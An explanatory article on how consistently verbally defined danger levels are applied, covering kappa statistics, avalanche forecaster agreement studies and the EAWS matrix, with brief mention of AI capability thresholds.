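# Danger levels defined in words: how consistently they are applied and understood, from avalanche scales to AI capability thresholds

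## What a danger level is and how agreement on it is measured

A danger level is one of a small number of ranked categories that an organisation uses to state how dangerous a situation or system is. European avalanche services publish one of five levels for each mountain region. Some AI developers use capability thresholds, which are described levels of AI ability at which the developer must add safeguards. Such schemes describe each level in a sentence or two, often with a signal word such as "considerable" or "critical", and give no probability. The rater, who may be a person or a body, compares the evidence with the descriptions and picks a level. Other people then act on that level, usually without seeing the evidence.

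### Order without distance

Danger levels form an ordinal scale, which means they have an order but no defined distance between them. The psychologist S. S. Stevens gave mineral hardness as a classic example in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). A mineral ranks above any mineral it can scratch, but the scratch doesn't show how much harder it is.

On an invented flood scale, rivers stay within their banks at level 1, water covers low roads at level 2, it enters some houses at level 3, and a town has to evacuate at level 4. Level 4 is worse than level 2, but that doesn't make it twice as bad, because the numbers only give the order of the levels. The flood service could renumber them 1, 2, 5 and 40 without losing any information.

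Stevens's test for a statistic is whether it still holds after that kind of renumbering, and averages fail it. Suppose one valley has a day at level 1 and a day at level 4, while its neighbour has two days at level 3. The first valley averages 2.5 and the second 3, so the second looks more dangerous. With the new numbers, the averages are 20.5 and 5, so the first looks more dangerous. Stevens would still allow averages of ranked scores because he thought they often led to useful results, but he pointed out that they go wrong to the extent that the steps between ranks are unequal. With danger levels, there is usually no way to know how unequal the steps are.

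### Boundaries in words and in numbers

A qualitative threshold is a boundary described in words, without a number, such as "water enters some houses". A numeric threshold uses a measurement, such as "the gauge at the bridge reads above 4.2 metres", and two people looking at the same gauge will almost always agree on whether it has been crossed.

A scheme can combine numbers and words. The 2023 safety policy of the AI developer Anthropic put numbers into its definition of a catastrophe (thousands of deaths, for example, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) but described its levels of AI danger in words. In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) objected that Anthropic had given no rigorous justification for the numbers, and that a developer could lobby for a higher death threshold to place its own system at a lower level.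 Even with a numerical boundary, somebody still has to estimate which side a case falls on, because future deaths cannot be measured.

Danger levels are defined in words partly because data are scarce. If an event has happened twice, or never, a probability to the nearest percent would suggest knowledge that nobody has. Words are also quick to pass on, and an organisation can tie a level to an action. This is useful because evacuating a town or locking down a model has to start at a definite point, even if the danger rises smoothly. *Analysis of noise and bias errors in intelligence information systems* (Labib, Chakhar and colleagues, 2022) describes British military analysts who work through large volumes of intercepted communications under time pressure. They score the risk of each report, typically from 1 to 5, and the team uses the scores to decide which reports to pursue. Anthropic's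 2023 levels likewise triggered stricter safeguards as a model moved up.

### What can go wrong

A level can mislead because its definition is ambiguous. "Some houses" might mean three or three hundred. Raters may also apply a clear enough definition differently, as when one forecaster rates the most likely flood and another rates the worst plausible one. And readers may misunderstand the level. A resident who sees "3 out of 4" may think of a middling day, while the forecaster expects homes to flood. Comparing raters with one another can expose the first two problems, though it often can't distinguish between them. A separate study is needed to find out how readers understand the level.

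Agreement between raters does not show that they are right. Inter-rater agreement is how often different raters assign the same level to the same case, whereas validity is whether the level tracks the danger it is meant to measure. Labib and colleagues imagine a group of analysts whose scores cluster tightly on the wrong level of a five-level risk scale. Validity does partly depend on agreement, however, because if two raters put the same flood at levels 2 and 4, at most one of them can be correct.

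Rating errors include bias, a rater's steady tendency to rate high or low, and noise, the unsystematic scatter between ratings. Labib and colleagues point out that measuring bias generally requires knowing the true level, while noise can be measured from the ratings alone. That probably explains why so much of the evidence on danger levels concerns agreement. Researchers can give twenty raters the same file, but they often can't find out how dangerous the situation really was.

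For quantities measured in units, bias and noise combine as mean squared error = bias² + noise², an equation given in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, a paper on cancer radiotherapy. On an ordinal scale the equation is only a guide to thinking, because squaring an error assumes that the distance between levels is meaningful.

Whether a difference between judges counts as bias or noise also depends on whether one looks at a single judge or at the whole system. Marketplace's *Wherever you look at human judgements, you are likely to find noise* (2021), an excerpt from a book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, includes a study of American asylum cases that were assigned to judges at random. One judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. Because the assignment was random, different caseloads are unlikely to explain so large a gap. If each judge was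 consistent, the gap reflects individual bias, but for an applicant who doesn't know which judge will hear the case, the outcome depends on chance. Kahneman and his co-authors take the perspective of the system that employs the judges, and call consistent differences between them "level noise".

### Percent agreement and kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases that two raters put at the same level. Its weakness is that raters who guessed would also agree some of the time. Kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

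$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the raters agreed, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance if each rater had assigned levels at random but used each level as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance.

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 cases, using only levels 2 and 3. In example (a), each rater puts 50 cases at each level. In example (b), each puts 90 at level 2 and 10 at level 3.

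| | Example (a) | Example (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose level 2 | 35 | 81 |
| First rater 2, second rater 3 | 15 | 9 |
| First rater 3, second rater 2 | 15 | 9 |
| Both choose level 3 | 35 | 1 |
| Observed agreement | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.40 | 0 |

In (a), two raters choosing at random would both say level 2 in 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of cases and both say level 3 in another 0.25, so chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, which means the raters achieved 40% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

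In (b) the raters agree more often, on 82 of the 100 cases. But chance alone would give agreement of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.82 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0. Of the ten cases that the first rater put at level 3, the second put only one there, the same number that picking ten cases at random would match on average. If one rater had never used level 3, percent agreement would have been higher, at 90%.

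This matters for danger levels because the high ones, which people most need to get right, are usually rare. A warning service could report 82% or 95% agreement while its forecasters had no shared idea of when to use the top level.

The pattern also occurs in real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two veterinary eye specialists who independently examined 60 dogs to decide which were fit to breed. For the left eyes, the specialists agreed on 53 dogs (88%), almost always on "yes", yet kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the data so that "yes" and "no" were about equally common, but kept the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

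A low kappa doesn't by itself prove that raters are incompetent, and that jump could be read as a fault in kappa, since the examiners disagreed about exactly as many dogs as before. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model*, a 2024 paper on an alternative to Cohen's method, describes his correction as an "always guess" model. Competent raters may find most cases obvious and guess on only a few, and then kappa subtracts agreement that didn't come from guessing. But a rare answer doesn't always make kappa low. "No" was also uncommon for the same dogs' right eyes, and kappa was 0.91 because the examiners agreed on six "no" cases and disagreed about only one dog.

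The more direct remedy is to measure agreement on the rare level separately, as Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) recommend in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* when the category of interest is rare. The measure is the number of cases that both raters put at a level, divided by the average of the two raters' totals for that level. In example (b) that is 1 out of 10, or 10%, for level 3, compared with 90% for level 2. For the dogs' left eyes it was 22% for "no". The calculation requires no assumption about guessing, and the results are just as discouraging.

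Kappa values from different schemes are therefore hard to compare. Equally careful raters can get very different kappas on a scheme in which half the cases are "high" and one in which 2% are. Kowalska and colleagues warn against comparing studies without checking how common each category was.

A single rater can also lower the agreement figure for a whole group. Vanbelle and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which five obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. On average, any two of them agree on 73% of recordings. One obstetrician calls recordings abnormal nearly twice as often as the others, and without that person average agreement rises to 88% and kappa from 0.45 to 0.75. An average over all pairs would hide this, and the remedy would be to talk to that obstetrician rather than rewrite the definitions.

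### When near misses count for less

Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements equally, so on a five-level scale, ratings of 2 and 3 count as the same amount of disagreement as ratings of 1 and 5. Weighted kappa penalizes larger disagreements more, then compares the total penalty with the total expected by chance.

*A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2024) illustrates weighted kappa with two experts who sorted 33 real fetal heart recordings into normal, suspicious and pathological. The experts agreed on 23 and were one step apart on the other ten. Linear weights give a one-step disagreement half the penalty of a two-step one, and quadratic weights give it a quarter. The same ratings yield a kappa of 0.55 without weights, 0.66 with linear weights and 0.77 with quadratic weights. Kappa rises because the experts were never two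 steps apart, although disagreements of that size would be expected by chance on about a fifth of the recordings.

Still, in all ten disagreements the second expert rated the recording one level higher than the first. The second expert called 12 recordings pathological, and the first agreed on only six of them. Although 0.77 is respectable agreement, the second expert consistently used a lower threshold for raising the alarm.

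The weights also assign distances between levels, which an ordinal scale does not define. Linear weights treat all steps as equal, and the usual weights penalise a rating that is too low as much as one that is too high. Neither assumption is obviously right for danger. Confusing levels 4 and 5 might lead to deaths, while the result of confusing levels 1 and 2 might be no worse than a missed outing.

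Weighted agreement figures can be especially high when no cases fall in the top grades of a scale. *Inter- and Intra-Rater Reliability of a Standardized Infrared Thermographic Cellulite Severity Classification*, a 2026 study of a five-grade medical scale, found no cases in the top two grades. With quadratic weights across all five grades, a one-grade disagreement received 94% of full credit, and the two weighted coefficients (close relatives of weighted kappa) were 0.949 and 0.963. With weights across only the three grades that occurred, a one-grade disagreement received 75%, and the coefficients fell to 0.786 and 0.845. Neither pair of coefficients is evidence of how consistently raters would apply the top two grades, and the same must hold for the highest level of any danger scale if that level has never been used.

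Researchers often translate kappa into words such as "moderate" and "substantial", which form a small ordinal scale with its own problems. In *Rating scales to inform balance exercise difficulty during rehabilitation* (2026), the same set of ratings shows "moderate" agreement with linear weights (0.58) and "substantial" agreement with quadratic weights (0.74). Vanbelle and colleagues advise against such labels, partly because they imply the same standard regardless of what is at stake. They suggest that a value of 0.70 might be acceptable for the heart rates of recreational runners but not for decisions during a birth.

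### Asking the same rater twice

Test-retest agreement is how often the same rater gives the same case the same level on a second occasion. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein report in the published excerpt from their book that when software developers estimated the completion time of the same task on two separate days, their estimates differed by 71% on average. Some fingerprint examiners also contradict their own earlier decisions about the same print.

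If the second rating in these studies comes too soon, the rater may remember the first, and if it comes too late, the thing being rated may have changed. For a health questionnaire in the German National Cohort, *Test–retest reliability of an infectious disease questionnaire* (2014) kept only people who answered again after 5 to 14 days. A snowpack can change overnight, so a fair retest of a danger level needs to use the same written evidence both times.

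The retest helps explain why raters disagree. If raters can't reproduce their own levels, some of the disagreement between them is noise, and debating the definition won't remove it. If each rater is consistent but they differ from one another, they are probably reading the definition differently or drawing the line in different places, and clearer wording or joint training is more likely to help. Consistency doesn't show that a rater is accurate, since one who always rates one level too low will still pass the retest perfectly.

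## Do avalanche forecasters given the same facts choose the same level?

Before 1993, the Alpine countries rated avalanche danger on incompatible scales. Switzerland had seven levels, France eight, Italy a different eight, and Austria and Bavaria six, according to PowderGuide's magazine history *Happy Birthday 20 Jahre Europäische Lawinengefahrenskala*. Alpine clubs and mountain guides objected because skiers had to cope with different levels within small areas. The warning services had been meeting since 1983, and in 1993, at Wildbad Kreuth, they agreed on a single five-level scale. Its wording has barely changed since, according to *Whether you're a beginner or an avalanche expert, your opinion counts* (2026), a page by the Swiss avalanche institute SLF.

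### The European and North American scales

ICGC's *European avalanche danger scale*, a page by a Catalan institute, has the full European wording. In shortened form it runs:

| Level | Snowpack | Triggering an avalanche | Natural avalanches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, low | Well bonded and stable in general | Usually takes a high load, in isolated spots on extreme terrain | Small and medium only |
| 2, moderate | Only moderately well bonded on some steep slopes | Possible, mostly with a high load | Very large ones unlikely |
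| 3, considerable | Moderately to poorly bonded on many steep slopes | Possible even with a low load | Some large ones in certain situations, very large ones in isolated cases |
| 4, high | Poorly bonded on most steep slopes | Likely even with a low load, on many steep slopes | In some cases, numerous large and often very large ones |
| 5, very high | Poorly bonded and largely unstable in general | No separate description | Numerous very large and often extremely large ones, even on gentler slopes |

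Some of these terms have a measurable meaning. A slope counts as steep above about 30 degrees. A low load is one skier riding softly, a snowshoer, or a group whose members keep at least 10 metres apart, while a high load is a bunched group, a snowmobile or explosives. But to choose between levels 2 and 3, a forecaster has to decide whether "some" or "many" steep slopes have weak snow, and the scale doesn't define either word with a number.

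Avalanche warning services use some levels much more often than others. *Avalanche Danger Scale*, a page by the association European Avalanche Warning Services (EAWS), estimates that level 2 applies for around half of the winter and level 3 for around 30%. Level 4 applies on a few days a winter and level 5 very rarely.

North American services introduced a slightly modified version in 1994, but each country described the levels differently. Canadian and American specialists began work on a common version in 2005 (Lazar, Trautman and colleagues, 2016, *North American Avalanche Danger Scale*). North America adopted it in the winter of 2010–11 and New Zealand in 2011. Its levels are low, moderate, considerable, high and extreme.

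The North American scale describes the likelihood of avalanches as unlikely, possible, likely, very likely or certain, and its 2010 revision added a column for their size and distribution, according to the Gallatin National Forest Avalanche Center's *The New and Improved Avalanche Danger Scale*. Older ratings covered only the probability of triggering an avalanche, as the Utah Avalanche Center's *Avalanche Danger Scale* explains.

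Each North American level also has its own travel advice. At "low", conditions are generally safe and travellers should watch for unstable snow on isolated features (City and Borough of Juneau, *Condition Levels*). At "high", people are advised not to travel in avalanche terrain, and at "extreme", to avoid all such terrain (City and Borough of Juneau, *North American Public Avalanche Danger Scale*).

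The raters are professional forecasters. In Switzerland, three are on duty together. They study data from weather stations, snowpack simulations and field reports, and each makes a separate assessment for the whole country before they agree on one forecast in a group discussion (Techel, Mayer and colleagues, *On the correlation between a sub-level qualifier refining the danger level*).

### Ten scenarios, 68 forecasters

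Lazar and colleagues tested whether forecasters choose the same level when given identical information. They based ten scenarios on real North American forecasts and replaced the place names with invented ones. Each scenario included the weather for the past 48 hours and the next 24, a description and profile of the snowpack, and a week of avalanche reports with photographs.

All 68 participants issued public avalanche forecasts as part of their jobs, 43 of them in the United States, 14 in Canada and 11 in New Zealand. They made up about two-thirds of all such forecasters in the three countries. They were told to imagine it was 6 a.m. and choose the highest danger level they expected in the next 24 hours.

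Forecasters came close to consensus on only one scenario. Little snow had fallen for two weeks, the only reported avalanche was a small one a week earlier, and 88% of forecasters chose "low" while the rest chose "moderate". In each of the other nine scenarios, only 40 to 63% chose the most popular level, and 73 to 98% chose one of the two most popular levels, which were adjacent. Forecasters chose at least three levels in all nine of these scenarios, and four of the five levels in two of them. One of those two involved rain on fresh snow, and the other involved new snow gradually adding weight to a weak layer deep in the snowpack. Lazar and colleagues note that both situations traditionally give forecasters trouble.

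Based on these shares, two forecasters picked at random would have chosen the same level roughly 30 to 50% of the time in the nine harder scenarios, compared with about 79% in the easy one.

In nine of the ten scenarios, the most popular level matched the one in the original forecast, which Lazar and colleagues found encouraging. But a skier reads one centre's forecast, which may differ from the level most popular among forecasters. The original level was also a forecaster's judgement, so matching it doesn't prove that the most popular level was right.

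Part of the disagreement came from systematic differences between countries. US forecasters tended to choose lower levels than Canadians and New Zealanders, and they were much less likely to choose "extreme". The countries agreed less when the danger was higher. Their distributions of ratings differed significantly in six scenarios, five of which had an original level of "considerable" or "high".

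National habits can't explain all of the disagreement, because forecasters in the same operation also chose different levels. In ten of the thirteen operations with three or more participants, colleagues' ratings covered three levels in at least one scenario. This happened in all seven operations with four or more participants.

Lazar and colleagues point out that the exercise lacked two things forecasters normally rely on. Forecasters usually follow the snowpack all season, and many find it hard to catch up after even a few days away. They can also discuss a difficult day with colleagues, whereas the participants worked alone. Both differences probably widened the spread of ratings. But the participants didn't have to decide which evidence to collect, a choice that can also lead real forecasters to different ratings. Each person rated each scenario only once, so the exercise couldn't show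 how many would have repeated their own answers.

Lazar and colleagues stress that even a one-level disagreement changes the travel advice. According to Avalanche Canada's *Danger Ratings*, skiers face difficult decisions about where to go at "considerable" and should avoid avalanche terrain altogether at "high". If a centre's forecasters would split between those two levels, the advice the public gets depends on who is on duty.

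### Agreement across borders in the Alps

Published forecasts avoid the artificiality of written scenarios, but the forecasters who issue them don't all have the same facts. In *Spatial consistency and bias in avalanche forecasts*, Techel, Mitterer and colleagues (2018) collected the levels that 23 of the roughly 30 forecast centres in the Alps issued on 477 days over four winters. The centres divide their territory into warning regions, and the researchers calculated how often neighbouring regions had the same level. Snow conditions vary from place to place, so neighbours shouldn't always match. But if all the centres used the scale in the same way, agreement shouldn't drop sharply at the borders between centres' territories.

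The median agreement between neighbouring regions was 91% when the same centre forecast both, but 63% when different centres did and 62% across national borders. Levels 2 and 3 make up about 80% of all forecasts, so regions with randomly drawn levels would still match about 40% of the time. Using that 40% as the chance agreement gives a kappa of about 0.85 for regions under the same centre and about 0.38 for those under different centres.

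Differences in altitude don't explain the gap. When Techel and colleagues compared only neighbouring regions of similar size and maximum altitude, agreement was 93% within centres and 63% between them. Agreement within centres was still 87% without the three centres that had the highest internal agreement. One of these was Switzerland, which gives one level to whole blocks of small regions, a practice that can raise a centre's internal agreement. In the Italian region of Lombardy, three centres with partly overlapping forecast areas agreed only 63% of the time.

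In the Silvretta mountains, for example, on the border between Switzerland and Austria, the Swiss regions had the same level as each other on 93% of days. They matched the neighbouring region in the Austrian state of Tyrol on 73% of days and the one in Vorarlberg, another Austrian state, on 64%. When the levels differed, the Swiss one was more often lower. Tyrol and Vorarlberg agreed on only 67% of days, but neither was consistently higher.

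To measure bias, Techel and colleagues used a ratio for each pair of neighbouring regions, $i$ and $j$:

$$B_{ij} = \frac{N_{\text{same}} + N_{i\,\text{higher}}}{N_{\text{same}} + N_{i\,\text{lower}}}$$

Each $N$ is a number of days. Suppose that over 100 days region $i$ has the same level as its neighbour on 60 days, a higher one on 10 and a lower one on 30. The ratio is then 70/90, or 0.78, and a ratio below 1 means region $i$ has the lower level more often than its neighbour. The ratio depends only on which region has the higher level, so the steps of the scale needn't be equal.

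Switzerland, Bavaria and Lower Austria had median ratios of 0.84 or less against their neighbours, while Lombardy, Salzburg and the French centre at Briançon had ratios of 1.19 or more. The contrast was strongest at levels 4 and 5. The median region across the Alps was at one of these levels on 2.5% of days, compared with about 10 to 15% in 12 regions in the south-west, nine of them under Briançon.

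Part of this comes from the size of the warning regions. A quarter of them are smaller than 160 km², and a tenth are larger than 1,310 km². If one valley in a large region is at level 4 and the rest is at level 3, the forecaster can publish either the highest level or the most widespread one. The European scale had no rule about which to choose, so two centres that agreed about every slope could still publish different levels. To test the effect of size, Techel and colleagues merged small regions in Switzerland and in Italy's Aosta Valley. With regions of about 800 km², a single level would have hidden some variation in about 15% of forecasts, and with regions of about 3,300 km², in about half. Publishing the highest level in each merged region also made levels 4 and 5 more common.

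Region size can't be the whole explanation, since the gap remained between regions of similar size. Real differences in snow are harder to rule out. Many of the borders follow the main Alpine divide, where the weather often differs from one side to the other, and Techel and colleagues had no snow or weather data to compare with the levels. The fall from 91% to 63% therefore probably overstates how differently the centres use the scale, although the low agreement in Lombardy suggests that much of the fall does come from how they use it. Techel and colleagues also warn that travellers are unlikely to know about these differences. A skier used to French forecasts might think that some Swiss level 3 forecasts were too low.

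### Observers in the same mountains

Switzerland also has trained observers, including mountain guides and ski area staff, who report their own estimate of the local danger. *On using local avalanche danger level estimates for regional forecast verification* (Techel and Schweizer, 2017) analysed almost 10,000 of these estimates from nine winters. In 1,673 cases, two observers had rated the same warning region on the same day, typically about 5 km apart. The two disagreed in 22% of these cases, rarely by more than one level.

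That is much higher agreement than in the scenario experiment, but the two results aren't directly comparable. The scenarios included some notoriously difficult situations, whereas the Swiss observers also reported on ordinary days. The observers had regular training from the same service, and most had probably seen the day's forecast before going out.

Some of the 22% must reflect real differences between slopes, since two people a few kilometres apart don't see the same snow. But in a thesis cited by Techel and Schweizer, Haladuick (2014) found that even observers who worked together from the same observations disagreed in 7% of cases.

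Pairs of observers disagreed 27% of the time at level 4 and 13% at level 1. Techel and Schweizer had expected the best agreement at level 4, when the signs of danger should be obvious. The level 4 figure comes from only 34 pairs, but pairs also disagreed 27% of the time on days when the forecast level had just gone up, which is a larger sample. On such days the danger may change between a morning and an afternoon observation, and bad visibility and limited access make it harder to judge.

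Most of the disagreement looked random. Techel and Schweizer estimate that only 5 to 15% of observers had a significant tendency to rate higher or lower than others nearby. On days with reports from both the valley floor and the backcountry, observers on the valley floor gave the higher level 18% of the time and the lower level 4% of the time.

The observers' estimates matched the official forecast 76% of the time. The forecast was higher in 20% of comparisons and lower in 4%. When the forecast was level 4, observers agreed only 28% of the time, the lowest rate for any level, and otherwise chose a lower level. This could mean that forecasters overuse level 4, and almost all earlier studies also found that forecasts tend to be cautious. But a forecast covers a much larger area than an observer can see in a day, and the observer may not be able to reach the most dangerous slopes.

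When all or most of several observers in a region agreed with each other, the match with the forecast rose to 85%. Techel and Schweizer estimated the match at 71% (standard deviation 8 percentage points) after allowing for disagreement between observers and the shortage of reports from quiet days. They think this supports a rule of thumb that the published level may be wrong on one or two days a week.

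Even the 71% figure may be too high, because the observers' estimates weren't independent of the forecast. Observers on the valley floor matched it 87% of the time, more often than those who had spent the day in the backcountry. Techel and Schweizer suggest that the valley observers may know their area better or may be anchoring on the published level.

### Why avalanches can't settle the matter

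A danger level describes what could happen, so it is hard to check against what did happen, though that would be a better test. At level 3, a slope may be ready to slide but stay in place all day because nobody skis it. The published level also affects the outcome by influencing how many people go into the backcountry.

Techel, Mitterer and colleagues explain that how forecasters can check a danger level depends on the level. At the high levels, they can sometimes count natural avalanches. At the low levels, most of the evidence comes from avalanches that people trigger, so somebody has to be there. A day without avalanches doesn't show that the snow was stable. Someone would have to dig many snow pits and test the layers to show that. Techel and Schweizer cite earlier work indicating that even when experts review a day with all the available information, the level they settle on may be no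 more than 90% accurate. They also doubt that a forecast's accuracy can exceed the rate at which individual observers in the same region agree.

Accident figures can still show whether the levels are in the right order on average, though not whether a particular day's level was correct. EAWS attributes about 5% of avalanche deaths to level 1, 30% to level 2, 50% to level 3 and 10% to level 4. Level 3 has the most deaths partly because it is common. Level 4 applies on about 2% of winter days in the area of one Alpine forecast, according to the educational version of EAWS's *Avalanche Danger Scale*. Dividing each level's share of deaths by its share of days gives about 0.25 at level 1, 0.6 at level 2, 1.7 at level 3 and 5 at level 4. The figures are rough, come from different areas and don't account for how many people were out. But deaths per day rise steeply with the level, as one would expect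 if the scale is broadly valid.

### Finer than five levels

Despite this disagreement, the Swiss service has divided the five levels further. Since the winter of 2016–17, its forecasters have first chosen a level and then added a plus, an equals sign or a minus (as in 3+) to show whether the danger is high, average or low within that level. They don't divide level 1, and they stopped dividing the levels for wet snow after a trial winter.

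The forecasters chose a level first and then a sub-level because people become unreliable when placing something on a scale of more than about seven points, but can make finer comparisons within a category they have already chosen. They had no written criteria for the sub-levels, so they relied only on their judgement of whether the danger was higher or lower within the level.

Nobody can measure the danger directly, so Techel, Mayer and colleagues tested whether the signs of danger increased from one sub-level to the next. They compared five winters of then-unpublished sub-levels with records of 8,956 natural avalanches and 1,814 triggered by people. They also used thousands of snow stability tests and reports of "whumpfs", the sudden collapse of a weak layer underfoot. To reduce the risk of circularity, they added data the forecasters had not used, including the output of two computer models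 and a comparison of accidents with nearly a million points on routes people had taken.

Higher sub-levels generally went with more unstable spots and more and larger avalanches. Techel and colleagues conclude that forecasters can, on average, judge the danger more finely than the five levels allow. This is some of the best evidence that avalanche ratings track real danger. But the findings are averages over many days, and three people had already discussed the forecasts, so they don't show that two forecasters working separately would choose the same sub-level.

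The Swiss service began publishing the sub-levels in the winter of 2022–23. Pierre Huguenin of the avalanche institute explains in Swissinfo's *New detailed Swiss avalanche danger scale helps assess risks* (2023) that after a heavy snowfall the public can now see the danger ease from 3+ to 3= and then 3−, where the old map would have shown 3 throughout.

The sub-levels also suggest why good forecasters often disagree by one level. If one forecaster rates a day 2+ and another rates it 3−, they almost agree, but on the five-level scale one warns the public of level 2 and the other of level 3. Some one-level disagreements are therefore probably due to rounding. Rounding can't explain why forecasters in the scenario experiment spread over three or four levels. To limit that kind of disagreement, EAWS introduced a lookup table in 2003, and has revised it since. The table is meant to make forecasters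 in European services derive the level from the same factors.

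## The European avalanche matrix: building a level from defined parts

The lookup table of 2003 used the same vocabulary as the danger scale, so it had the same faults. Müller, Techel and Mitterer (2025) list several in Part A of *The EAWS matrix, a decision support tool*. The scale doesn't define its words for stability, frequency or probability, and avalanche professionals attach very different numbers to probability words. The scale's two columns partly repeat each other, because the load needed to set off an avalanche depends on how stable the snow is. Some translations depart from the original German, and individual avalanche services may have developed their own interpretations of the scale.

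The scale also has gaps. No level describes snow that is moderately to poorly bonded, as at level 3, but only on some steep slopes, as at level 2.

The 2003 table filled such gaps by assigning a level to every combination of the old terms. It was based on the experience of six forecasters, each from a different country, but nobody documented how they chose the levels. Two newer versions appeared in 2016 and 2017, and each service then used whichever table it preferred, or none. In 2022 EAWS adopted a new table, the EAWS Matrix, and revised it in 2025. EAWS says the aim is to "exclude subjective influences as far as possible".

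### Three factors and their classes

Forecasters using the matrix rate three factors separately and then look up the danger level. Snowpack stability is how readily the snow at a given point will release an avalanche. Frequency is how common points with that stability are. Avalanche size is the destructive potential of the largest avalanche that forecasters must account for.

The choice of factors has some support in data. Techel, Müller and Schweizer analysed stability tests and avalanche records from Switzerland and Norway in *On the importance of snowpack stability, the frequency distribution of snowpack stability, and avalanche size* (2020). Spots with the weakest snow became more frequent as the danger level rose, while the size of the day's largest avalanche increased only at the higher levels.

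EAWS's *Determination of the avalanche danger level in regional avalanche forecasting* (2025) defines the classes, here in shortened form:

| Factor | Class | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Very poor | Avalanches release naturally or very easily |
| | Poor | A single skier can trigger one |
| | Fair | Hard to trigger; may take explosives |
| | Good | Stable |
| Frequency | Many | Such points are abundant |
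| | Some | Neither many nor a few |
| | A few | Limited in number, but still relevant |
| | None or nearly none | Absent, or too rare to matter |
| Size | 1 | Unlikely to bury a person, except in unfavourable terrain |
| | 2 | May bury, injure or kill a person |
| | 3 | May destroy cars and small buildings |
| | 4 | May destroy trucks, trains and fairly large buildings |
| | 5 | May devastate the landscape |

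In theory frequency is a percentage:

$$f_i = \frac{n_i}{n}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of points in stability class $i$ and $n$ is the total number of points in avalanche terrain. But EAWS doesn't set the percentages at which "a few" becomes "some" and "some" becomes "many". Few forecasters have enough evenly spread observations to calculate this share, and the right thresholds would depend on the kind of evidence. For example, the share of slopes that avalanche on their own may be lower than the share of stability tests with a "very poor" result, yet a forecaster might reasonably call both "many".

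The forecaster first identifies the avalanche problems, which are typical situations such as new snow or wind-packed snow, and works out where and when each is present. For each problem, the forecaster looks for points with very poor stability. If there are none, or nearly none, the forecaster considers poor stability, and then fair. When all the snow has good stability, the level is 1. Otherwise the forecaster rates the frequency of the weakest relevant class and the largest avalanche size, then looks up the level in a table with 45 cells, covering three stability classes, three frequencies and five sizes. If several problems are present, the highest level generally applies to the whole region.

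That last rule removes one source of disagreement between neighbouring centres, but their regions can still differ in size. EAWS requires each service to keep its own smallest unit of assessment consistent and treats consistency between services only as an ideal.

### How forecasters filled the table

Since nobody can measure avalanche danger directly, the levels in the 45 cells had to come from forecasters. In spring 2022 Müller and his co-authors invited forecasters across Europe to assign a level to each combination independently. A forecaster who was unsure could name two levels, and the first choice then received 67% of their vote and the second 33%. Forecasters could leave a cell blank if the combination seemed implausible.

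The survey received 60 responses. The researchers added 14 versions of the table from members of the EAWS working group (five from 2019 and nine from 2022) and two based on Swiss data, for a total of 76 responses from 12 countries. According to Müller and colleagues, Italy supplied 18 of them and Norway 15, while Romania and Slovenia supplied one each. All responses counted equally, so Italian and Norwegian practice had the most influence on the result. The working group's two rounds also served as a test-retest check, but the paper gives no figure for how consistent the members were.

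For each cell, the researchers took the median response because an average doesn't suit an ordinal scale. In 27 cells, the middle half of the responses extended to a second level, which they kept in brackets. Only 18 cells had a clear majority for one level, and the leading level received 67% of the vote on average.

Some of that spread came from individual forecasters hesitating between levels rather than from disagreement among them. If every forecaster had named the same first and second choices, the leading level would still have received only 67%. But the figure is low for people who all had the same three ratings. In a cell split 67 to 33 between two levels, two votes drawn at random match about 56% of the time.

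Agreement was highest at the ends of the scale. Very poor stability at many points, with avalanches up to size 5, got 99% support for level 5. Fair stability at a few points, with avalanches of size 1, got 97% for level 1. Two other cells stood out:

- very poor stability, many points and size 3, with 85% for level 4
- poor stability, some points and size 3, with 84% for level 3

Both correspond closely to the old scale's descriptions of those levels, which probably explains the agreement.

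In seven cells, the most commonly chosen danger level had a share of 55% or less. One of these cells combined fair stability, a few points and size 4, which describes a very large avalanche that is hard to trigger and could start in only a few places. Many forecasters left the cells for fair stability and very large avalanches blank, so low agreement there may matter little in practice.

Responses also differed by country. The average Scottish response had five cells at level 5, compared with two for the average Norwegian or Swiss response. The forecasters were all rating the same descriptions, so differences in snow or access to data can't explain the gap. They may have pictured different things when they read "many" or "very poor", or had different ideas of what level 5 requires.

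### From a snowfall forecast to level 3

In a worked example from Müller and colleagues, snow covers the terrain well, the surface is soft, and there is no pronounced weak layer underneath. The forecast is for 40 cm of new snow above the treeline within 24 hours, with moderate to strong north-westerly wind and a temperature rise from −10°C to about −3°C.

The forecaster identifies two avalanche problems. New snow is a problem on all slopes above the treeline. It could slide as loose snow or as a slab, a cohesive layer that breaks away as a unit. Wind slabs are a problem on the eastern and southern slopes, where the wind deposits snow. The forecaster expects them to release naturally in some places but can't tell whether they will reach size 2 or size 3, because that depends on how much snow falls and where the wind puts it. The table then gives these levels:

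| Avalanche type | Weakest stability | Frequency | Size | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New snow, loose | Very poor | Many | 1 | 2 (3) |
| New snow, slab | Poor | Many | 2 | 3 |
| Wind slab, if medium | Very poor | Some | 2 | 3 |
| Wind slab, if large | Very poor | Some | 3 | 3 (4) |

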